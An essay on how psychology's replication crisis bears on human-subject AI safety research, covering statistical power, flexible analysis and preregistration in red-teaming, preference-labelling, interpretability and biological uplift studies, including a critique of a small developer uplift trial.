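# What psychology's replication crisis implies for AI safety studies that rely on people

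## The replication crisis and the AI safety studies that depend on people

In the early 2010s, psychologists discovered that many published findings in their field could not be reproduced when researchers repeated the experiments with new participants. This became known as the replication crisis. Medicine and other social sciences had similar trouble, but psychology drew most of the attention, partly because some of the findings that failed were famous. Two teams failed to replicate a much-cited 1996 finding that people walked more slowly after reading words about old age. The social psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception, and later attempts to replicate them found no effect. Many colleagues were disturbed by how ordinary Bem's methods were.

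AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, now relies on people in similar ways. In its studies, people try to provoke models into bad behaviour, choose the better of two replies, work with explanations of what a model is doing, and attempt difficult tasks with and without AI help. Companies and governments base decisions on the results. If the causes of psychology's failures also affect these studies, some of those decisions rest on weaker evidence than they seem to.

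### The terms

In a typical psychology experiment, researchers compare two groups, find a difference, and ask whether chance could have produced it. The p-value measures something narrower, which is how often a study like this one would show a difference at least as large if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists.

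An effect size measures how big an effect is. The p-value does not measure this, and it is not the probability that a finding is false. One common measure of effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. Another is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to about 6%.

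Three ways of checking a finding also need separate names. Replication means studying the same question again with new data. Reproduction means running the same analysis again on the same data, and it can fail because of a coding mistake or because nobody can find the data. A robustness check tests whether the finding holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data. A study can reproduce and still not replicate, because rerunning the analysis on an unlucky sample gives the same misleading number every time.

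Researchers have used "reproducibility" and "replication" loosely. The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, acknowledges in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which makes them replications.

### What the replications found

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the first systematic measurement of reproducibility in psychology. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. To limit cherry-picking, the coordinators released articles in small batches, starting with the first twenty from each journal. Teams normally repeated the last experiment in an article and chose one key result beforehand. They asked the original authors for materials and comments, registered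 their plans publicly, and chose samples large enough to give an average statistical power of 92%, meaning a 92% chance of a significant result if the true effect was as large as the original one.

Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have reached statistical significance. Only 35 (36%) did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. The replication teams considered 39 of the 100 replications successful.

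Findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Of the 32 findings with an original p-value below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with only 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04. Half of the effects from cognitive psychology replicated, against a quarter of those from social psychology, and surprising results replicated less often than unsurprising ones. The teams' experience and expertise made little difference. This weakens the common defence that the people repeating the original studies lacked the necessary skill, though correlations across 100 studies cannot rule it out.

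A much wider test followed in April 2026 as part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. With each paper counted once, 49.3% produced a significant result with the same pattern as the original, 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, or from roughly 6% of shared variation to 1%. Psychology's replication rate was 49.0%, close to the overall rate.

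The most common criterion for a successful replication is a significant result with the same pattern as the original, but there are others. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that the new data leave plausible. By that test, a replication that finds a real but much smaller effect counts as a failure. The highest rate comes from pooling the old and new data and testing the total, so the original success, and any bias behind it, contributes to the result.

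Not everyone accepts this way of measuring replication. *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), a blog post, objects that only one of the thirteen approaches is coherent. Rubin, in *Critical Metascience Roundup*, relays an argument by Berna Devezer and Erkan Buzbas that an average over such different experiments has no stable scientific meaning. Their objection matters when applying the figure to other fields. A 49% success rate for social science papers does not imply that half of AI safety findings would fail. The causes of failed replications might carry over, but each needs to be checked against how the AI studies work.

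### Why effects shrink

Some decline would occur even if every researcher had behaved properly. Replications sometimes miss true effects, so the expected number of successes in the 2015 project was 89, not 97. A replication may also differ from the original in some way that nobody thought important.

Selecting only significant results also inflates estimates of an effect. Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.2, and many teams each study it with 50 people. Their estimates will scatter around 0.2, but a correlation in a sample that size has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the usual threshold. Every team that reports a significant positive result has therefore overestimated the effect. Anyone who repeats only those studies will, on average, find a correlation close to 0.2, which is lower than the original results. This decline is called regression to the mean.

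Both replication projects looked almost entirely at positive results, so both should show effects shrinking because of selection. It is less clear how much of the SCORE decline this explains. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of all claims were significant. Their decision to take only positive claims therefore excluded about a tenth of the claims, which seems too few to cut the median effect by more than half. Most of the selection presumably happened before the papers were published.

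That points to causes researchers can address. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares how research goes wrong in psychology and machine learning, and much of its account of psychology matches the explanations that Tyner and colleagues list. Small samples gave many studies low power, so their significant results tended to exaggerate the size of effects. Flexible analysis let researchers choose, often without realising it, whichever defensible analysis gave the answer they hoped for. Weak measures buried real differences in noise or captured something other than the concept the study made claims about. Researchers drew conclusions about people in general from narrow samples of people and materials, such as students at Western universities. Journals preferred positive results, so failures tended to stay unpublished.

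The other two checks, reproducibility and robustness, also revealed problems. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE researchers found data available for only 24% of the 600 papers they examined. When they tried to reproduce 143 papers, they got at least approximately the published result for 74%. A companion project on robustness gave the data from 100 papers to independent analysts.

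A claim can pass these tests and still be wrong. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share a confounding factor or a faulty measure, and so support the same wrong interpretation. This may be the more troubling possibility for AI safety. A thousand raters could prefer long, confident replies today, and another thousand could prefer them next year, even if those replies are not the accurate ones.

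### What people do in AI safety studies

The argument that AI safety is partly a science of people predates today's chatbots. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) considered teaching AI systems human values by asking people questions. They argued that the quality of the answers depends on people's biases, knowledge and attention, and that only experiments can show how good the answers are. Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner, so it works only if people are good enough judges.

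AI systems could not argue at length in 2019, so Irving and Askell suggested that people stand in for them in debates. In one prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who could not see the picture. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result because a human liar struggles to invent details quickly, and an AI might not. They also expected a statistical difficulty, since testing many variations on debate takes many questions, debaters and judges. Language models can now argue at length, so they can replace the human debaters, but researchers still need to know how well people judge.

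Four kinds of study now make up most of this work.

In red-teaming, people play the attacker and try to make a model produce harmful output. In a 2022 exercise, for example, the AI company Anthropic told participants to "make the AI behave badly" and left the rest largely to their judgement. A judge, who may be the attacker, then decides whether each reply was harmful. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. Developers use the results to find weaknesses to repair, and the rate can also inform a decision about whether a model is ready for release. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 38 human-run exercises and 190 works on automated methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. In the human-run exercises, participants ranged from crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online for short paid tasks, to licensed professionals and security specialists,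 and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

Preference labelling is a much smaller task. A rater might see a question about a persistent headache with two replies, one brisk and one long and reassuring, and create a preference label by clicking on the better one. As Irving and Askell describe it, developers collect many of these labels, train a model to predict them, and then train the AI system to give answers that the model scores highly. The labels therefore help determine what the system treats as a good answer. The system learns raters' mistakes along with their wisdom, because it may have no standard of truth apart from what people rewarded.

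An interpretability user study tests whether an explanation of a model helps people understand it. For example, a tool might highlight the words that most influenced each decision by a model that screens loan applications. Researchers show half of the participants applications with the highlights and the other half applications without them, then ask everyone to predict what the model will do with a new application. If the people who saw highlights predict better, they have learned something about the model from the explanation. The result is evidence about whether the people who oversee such a system should rely on the tool, or whether it only makes them feel better informed.

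Uplift studies measure how much an AI system adds to what people can do, often in areas where the skill could be dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group. The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well relative to the other group about three times in four by chance.

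That result does not prove there was no effect, because so few people finished that the trial had little power. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Other uplift studies have had quite different results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists one in which AI access multiplied the accuracy of 57 novices by 4.16, though that study took place on computers rather than at a laboratory bench.

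Uplift results inform decisions about whether to deploy a model and what safeguards it needs, though how directly is disputed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that no single go/no-go decision currently depends on such a study, so researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and abandon formal significance tests. This argument has some merit, particularly for small pilots. But a description still ends up supporting claims like "the model gives novices little help", and a policymaker who relies on that claim needs to know whether it would hold for a second group of novices.

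### Where the comparison with psychology strains

A social psychologist who recruits fifty students wants to learn about people, whereas a company that recruits fifty red-teamers mostly wants to learn about its model and uses the people to measure it. The company therefore needs to sample the items being judged, such as conversations, as carefully as it samples people. If fifty raters all judge the same ten conversations, their ratings may establish how people see those ten but reveal little about how the model behaves in the next thousand.

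Two raters can disagree over whether a reply is offensive without either being wrong, unlike two thermometers that give different readings of the same temperature. The raters may hold different values, or one may have clicked carelessly. Averaging their scores is sensible if the cause is carelessness, but it handles a difference in values poorly.

Uplift and interpretability studies are closer to ordinary psychology, since their claims are about what people manage to do with a system. Psychology's lessons about sample size and analysis apply to these studies with little change, but need more adaptation for red-teaming and preference labelling.

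The other difference is that the thing under study may not stay the same. A psychologist in 2015 could assume that people's memories still worked much as they had in 2008. During the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants gained access to ChatGPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. When the researchers published their paper in February 2026, they warned that newer tools and more practised users might change the result, and that it should not be taken as a worst-case estimate.

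Replication then becomes hard even to define. Tyner and colleagues met a mild form of this problem in political science. If a 2009 American study used President Obama as its example, should someone repeating it today use Obama again, or whoever is president now? The answer depends on which features of the example the original claim was about. An AI researcher who repeats a 2025 study with a 2026 model faces the same choice, but usually has less say in it because the company may have withdrawn the old model. If the result changes, the original may have been a fluke or the new model may behave differently, and the researcher can't tell which from the repeated study alone.

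Studies in which people rate stored text avoid much of this problem. New raters can score the same pair of replies years later, even when nobody can run the model that wrote them. Researchers can also reuse a model if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. An uplift trial on a commercial model can't be repeated in either way. Hong and colleagues can keep their participants' chat logs, but a new group of novices would ask their own questions and would need the models of summer 2025 to answer them.

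## Sample size and statistical power

An uplift trial on a commercial model can usually be run only once, so it has to be large enough to be informative on its own. Researchers can estimate the required sample size before recruiting anyone by using statistical power, the chance of detecting a true effect of a given size.

### How the arithmetic works

Suppose researchers test whether explanations help people predict a model's decisions by randomly giving explanations to n people and withholding them from another n. They score everyone's predictions and estimate the effect as Cohen's d. That estimate would vary if they repeated the study with new people, and the standard error, here about √(2/n), is the typical size of the variation. The 2 appears because each group's average contributes its own error. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

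At the usual threshold, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is d, the estimates from repeated studies form a bell curve around d, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. A study therefore has 80% power when d is 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors above zero:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

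n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7 / d²

If the true effect is 0.3, the average person with explanations would do better than about 62% of people without them. The formula gives 15.7 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group. An effect half that size would need about 700 per group.

Now suppose the researchers recruit only 25 people per group. The standard error is 0.28, so an estimate has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant. Since the estimates scatter around 0.3, only about 18% of them exceed that threshold. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, with a true effect of 0.3 throughout and counting only significant results in the right direction.

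| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 10% | 1.09 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 18% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 32% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 56% | 0.40 |
| 175 | 0.21 | 80% | 0.34 |

With 25 people per group, the study misses a real effect about four times in five. When it does detect one, the estimate has to be nearly twice the true size or larger, and on average it is more than twice. The same selection made psychology's effects shrink on replication, and the last column shows how quickly the exaggeration grows as samples get smaller.

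Small studies can also get the direction of an effect wrong. This is rare when the true effect is 0.3, but when it is 0.1, about 16% of the significant results from groups of 25 point the wrong way, and the average significant estimate is nearly seven times too large. Statisticians call these type S (sign) and type M (magnitude) errors. In a 2014 paper that popularised the terms, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin advised researchers to calculate both using an effect size from outside the study, because a small study's own estimate is unreliable.

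Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true, as Katherine Button and colleagues stressed in a 2013 paper about neuroscience. Suppose researchers test 100 explanation tools, of which ten have an effect of 0.3 and ninety have no effect. With 25 people per group, about two of the useful tools and two of the useless ones produce a significant result in their favour. With 175 people per group, about eight of the useful tools do, while the number of useless ones stays at about two.

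### Ratings of language systems

The same reasoning applies when people choose between two systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), by Dallas Card and colleagues, gives the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer system B. A researcher who asks 25 of them has about a 30% chance of getting a significant result, and would need to ask about 85 for 80% power. Card and colleagues found that underpowered experiments were widespread in research on language systems, and that few papers gave enough detail for readers to check their power. The most common design for a human rating study was too small to detect the modest differences between models that researchers often looked for.

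As models improve, people have to make more judgements to tell them apart, because strong systems differ less often and in subtler ways. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, made this point and reported that the median human evaluation covered 100 texts. If raters prefer one system 52% of the time, detecting that preference with 80% power takes about 4,900 judgements, and more if each rater supplies many of them.

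The survey cites a suggestion that automatic metrics may be more reliable than human ratings when there are too few ratings. Developers have moved toward automatic judges, but they still need people to check them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection calibrated an automatic judge on human preference labels while training Beam, its open-weight model. The judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model 56.5% of the time, and the figure from human raters was 56.3%. Reflection's regular batches of labels covered 200 to 300 prompts. If this check used 250, the human figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the near-perfect match is partly luck.

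### When "no significant effect" becomes "no risk"

Psychology's reformers worried mostly about false positives, because journals preferred to publish positive results. An AI developer often has the opposite incentive, because a finding that its model gives no dangerous help supports releasing the model. A small study is likely to produce that finding even if the model does give dangerous help.

Reflection ran a trial of this kind before it released Beam. Ten people without scientific training used Beam to plan a hazardous laboratory project, and another ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. They had five hours, and an expert scored the plans against a weighted checklist. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges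 that the sample was small and the study was "not statistically significant", but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it could not measure what either model added. The sample is also far too small to establish that success is rare. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

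The comparison with Kimi K3 does suit the narrower question of whether releasing Beam adds danger when Kimi is already available. Reflection poses that question in its risk framework, and it treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. But a trial with ten people per group provides little evidence on that question either. The user who scored 56 arguably deserves more attention than the two medians of zero, since the danger may come from the unusual person whom a model helps a lot.

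A better approach is to report the range of effect sizes that the data leave plausible and compare it with the smallest effect that would matter. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 25 people per group, that is about 0.55 standard deviations in each direction, so a study that observed no difference would still be compatible with an effect of 0.3, or even 0.5.

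An equivalence test looks for evidence that an effect is too small to matter. An ordinary test assumes there is no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would worry them, then assume the true effect is at least that large and look for evidence that it is smaller. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to reject effects above the margin and one to reject effects equally far below zero. Passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between those two limits. A developer concerned only about misuse needs just the upper test, because it does no harm if AI makes attackers less competent.

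With 25 people per group, the 90% interval extends 0.47 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so even an observed difference of zero could not rule out an effect of 0.3. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of showing that it is below the 0.3 margin takes 2(1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.3², or about 138 people per group. An equivalence test therefore gives a company seeking reassurance a reason to recruit more people, rather than rewarding small samples as happens when it can cite a non-significant result. Choosing the margin is still a judgement about acceptable risk, and researchers should make it before they see the data.

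Small samples also limit what red-teaming can show. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, a model that handles millions of conversations could fail many times. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble the people the company hired, which they may not.

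### What the uplift trials can and cannot rule out

Even a carefully planned trial can end up with little power. Hong and colleagues designed their laboratory trial assuming that 18.8% of participants with only the internet would complete the core tasks, compared with 40.4% of those with AI. About 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that gap. But only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Detecting a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would have required roughly 320 people per group.

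The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' chances of success by about three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. If the researchers had set a tripling of the success rate as their margin, the trial would have ruled it out, but it could not rule out a doubling.

The same result looks more reassuring in percentage points, where the interval runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed before the results were known had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed, a gap of 15 points. The trial's result is hard to reconcile with a gap that large. But an increase of 7 points would still double the number of novices who could finish the work, so a policymaker worried about rare, capable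 attackers might find the ratio more relevant.

One of the trial's researchers reports in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, since the data are evidence against the large effects that many experts expected. But concluding that AI cannot teach laboratory skills would be a mistake.

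In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chat logs and notebooks to see where people had failed. They focused on a step that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices at that step, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination in their final attempt. Twelve people then succeeded at the hands-on work that followed. That is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so lack of manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They think future trials might find more uplift.

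For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies in biology, software, medicine and other fields. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three exceeded 1,000. A study that splits 110 people evenly between two groups has 80% power only for effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or larger. The researchers did not expect three of the 16 studies ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons, which makes it harder to combine small studies into a more precise estimate.

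Studies of weapons-related risks have often been even smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, and a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants. The first two found no significant uplift, and the third found no evidence of it. Given their size, all three could easily have missed a moderate effect.

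*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a fourfold gain in accuracy among 57 novices. A small sample can detect an effect that large, so low power is less of a worry here. But only ten of the novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, completed the written and multiple-choice tests, which they did over two months, while the other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically completed one programming task each. The written results therefore depend on ten people, however many questions they answered, and another ten might use the models quite differently.

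### Whether uplift studies should seek power at all

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that seeking power "does not make sense" for uplift studies. It describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the other group completed the task. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about one time in four. With five people per group, the difference has to be at least four successes to be statistically significant.

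The Los Alamos researchers reject formal testing because participants vary so much in aptitude and motivation, and because success is hard to measure. But variation between people is the reason to recruit more of them, and the paper's own suggestion about sample size supports doing so. It proposes that the size of the AI group should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. This is effectively a power calculation, but a lenient one, because a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such case. A 95% chance would take about 300 people.

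The paper's other defence is that no go/no-go decision depends on such a study. That defence has weakened since the paper appeared in December 2025. Less than a year later, Reflection cited its own 20-person trial when it rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model adds little to what is already available. The trial was only one input to the rating, but Reflection cannot recall Beam's weights if the rating turns out to be wrong.

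*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological risks. A report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how uncertain the results are, and what evidence would show its conclusions to be wrong. The first version covers automated benchmarks and includes preliminary guidance on uplift studies, which calls for large samples and warns against overstating results from small ones. STREAM sets standards only for reporting, so a ten-person study could still meet them if it were reported candidly. If the same checklist applied to uplift trials, Reflection's report would have had to state which scores would count as material uplift and whether the company had registered its criteria in advance.

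*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers who have no better estimate plan for a standardized effect of 0.3 to 0.4, and that they require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. For 80% power, that means about 296 people per group for an effect of 0.3, or 167 for 0.4. Testing whether AI helps some kinds of people more than others takes roughly four times as many. The paper also recommends that researchers report confidence intervals, decide in advance how large an effect would matter in practice, and consider equivalence testing when they expect little or no effect.

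The stricter threshold makes sense when a company claims that its product raises productivity, because it guards against false positives. In studies of dangerous capabilities, it could do harm if researchers adopted it without the other recommendations. With 175 people per group and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the power from 80% to about 50%, so a study would miss real uplift about half the time. The recommendations on intervals and equivalence testing matter more for safety, because they prevent a missed effect from being mistaken for proof of safety.

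Large trials are expensive, though perhaps less so than people assume. According to METR, the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. Developers released four leading models during the trial. METR argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and that adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies use at each release. METR acknowledges that this works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. It would not help with a model like Beam, whose weights are already public.

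Researchers can also get more information from each participant. The Los Alamos paper recommends dividing a task into segments and recording what happens in each. Hong and colleagues did something similar in an exploratory analysis and found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This suggests a benefit that the pass/fail result did not show, although getting further is not the same as finishing.

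The Los Alamos paper recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a high success rate in the control group leaves little room for improvement. This can create a problem if almost nobody succeeds with AI either, as happened in the trials by Hong and colleagues and by Reflection, because comparing success rates then reveals very little. Recording partial progress also helps with this problem, and a larger pilot would help researchers choose a task of suitable difficulty before they commit to a full trial.

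Sample size is only part of what makes a trial informative. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed talked less about statistical estimation than about defining what they were testing and knowing where the results would apply. Models changed during their studies, and people in control groups could often get AI help elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites an argument by the psychologist Simine Vazire and colleagues that reformers in psychology focused too much on statistics and neglected such problems. Even a trial with thousands of participants and a very precise estimate would understate the effect of AI if half the control group had been using a chatbot at home.

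## Flexible analysis and preregistration

Even a large trial run by honest researchers can mislead if they decide how to analyse the data after seeing them.

### False positives without fraud

If researchers run five independent tests at the 5% level and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty tests, it is 64%. Tests on the same data are usually correlated, so the chance rises more slowly, but it still rises.

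In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used ordinary research practices to produce evidence for an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. They reported that 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

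The data were real and the calculations were correct, but this account left a lot out. The psychologists went on to reveal that they had also played a third song to another group, asked roughly a dozen questions, and checked the results after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

They then simulated thousands of experiments in which no effect existed, with 20 people per group. Each of four freedoms alone raised the false positive rate above 5%. The rate was 9.5% when researchers could measure two related outcomes and report whichever of them (or their average) was significant, and 7.7% when they could add ten people per group if the first result was not significant. It was 11.7% when they could control for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four freedoms, the rate was 60.7%.

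Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers who ran only one test may still have a multiple-comparisons problem if they would have run a different test on different data. Suppose a team asks equal numbers of doctors and nurses to compare two chatbots that are in fact equally good. The team notices a larger difference in the doctors' ratings, thinks of a sensible reason why doctors would be more discerning, and tests only the doctors' ratings. If the nurses' ratings had shown the larger difference, the team would have tested those instead. It therefore gets a false positive whenever either group's ratings would have produced one. If each test has a 5% false positive rate, this happens 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the time.

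Gelman and Loken show that a test keeps its 5% false-positive rate if researchers decide what to exclude, how to code answers and which groups to compare before they see the data. If any of those choices depend on the data, the true rate can be much higher, even when researchers run only one test.

Gelman and Loken use Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception as an example. In the first, 100 students guessed the position of erotic pictures better than chance, but did no better than chance with other pictures. Bem replied that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came before the data. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that other results would also have fitted the theory. If the students had done worse than chance on the erotic pictures, Bem could have concluded that arousal interfered with their extrasensory perception.

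A p-value can be wrong because of analyses the researchers never ran. It describes how often data like these would appear if there were no effect, so calculating it correctly requires knowing what the researchers would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is minor when real differences are large and measurements are precise. Some flexible analysis probably won't change the result of a comparison between a very good model and a very bad one, but it may change the result when the two models are similar.

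### When several analysts use the same data

The SCORE robustness project measured how much such choices matter. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave each claim, with its paper and original data, to at least five analysts. Each analyst chose the method that seemed best. In total, 457 analysts did 504 reanalyses.

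Only 34% of the reanalyses produced an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% produced one within 0.20. The conclusions were more consistent, with 74% of reanalyses supporting the original claim, 24% finding no effect or an unclear one, and 2% finding the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how a reader plans to use the result. A reader choosing between two models may only need to know which is better, so the relevant figure is the 74% agreement on conclusions. But the analysts often disagreed about the size of the effect, which a reader needs to know to judge whether an uplift effect is small enough to ignore.

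Neither the analysts' self-rated statistical expertise nor sample size explained the disagreement. Sample size presumably did not matter because more data reduces random error but does not show which analysis is right. The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 in the original papers. Some of that decline is expected, because the project selected claims with a significant original result.

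All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the claims from experiments, compared with less than a third of the claims from observational data. This is encouraging for uplift trials and interpretability studies that assign people to groups at random. Red-teaming records look more like observational data, because participants choose their own attacks and decide when to give up.

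The true variation could be larger than these figures suggest, because the project excluded papers whose results it had tried and failed to reproduce, and because the analysts could see the original method, which may have influenced their own. It could also be smaller, because some analysts may have wanted to find something new.

### Forks in labelling and red-teaming

Suppose 500 raters each compare one reply from model A with one from model B. Eighty call B's reply much better and 152 call it slightly better. Fifty call A's reply much better, 148 call it slightly better, and the other 70 call it a tie. The researchers also notice that 50 raters finished suspiciously fast. Thirty of those raters preferred A and 20 preferred B.

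| How the researchers score the ratings | Share preferring B | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 54.0% | 0.10 |
| Count each tie as half a win for each model | 53.4% | 0.10 |
| Drop the ties and the fast raters | 55.8% | 0.02 |
| Count only "much better" | 61.5% | 0.009 |

All four methods are defensible. Researchers who hoped to show that B was better could choose either of the last two, and those who wanted to report no clear difference could choose either of the first two. The company could also announce that raters found B at least as good 60% of the time, while a competitor could say that raters preferred B only 46% of the time.

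Researchers can exclude raters for answering too quickly, failing attention checks, or disagreeing with everyone else. The cutoffs are often arbitrary. Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 psychology articles and found that some researchers discarded reaction times below 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300. Excluding raters who disagree with the majority is especially risky because it removes people with unusual but sincere opinions along with careless ones.

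If raters can answer "unsure", researchers also have to choose how to count that answer. Many analyses would treat it as a tie, even though a rater who cannot judge two replies differs from one who thinks they are equally good.

Labels often arrive in batches, which makes it tempting to stop collecting them as soon as the result looks clear. Researchers who test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result will get a false positive about 14% of the time. The rate would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each test includes the data from earlier batches. Checking more often raises the rate. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who started with ten people per group and tested each time one person was added to each group, up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22% of the time.

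AI safety researchers may have to decide how to handle different versions of a model, a choice psychologists rarely face. If the provider updates a model halfway through a study, researchers can pool the results from both versions, analyse them separately, or discard one set. They can also decide whether to keep a reply that was cut short or generate another. If they make these decisions after seeing the ratings, they can favour one model without noticing.

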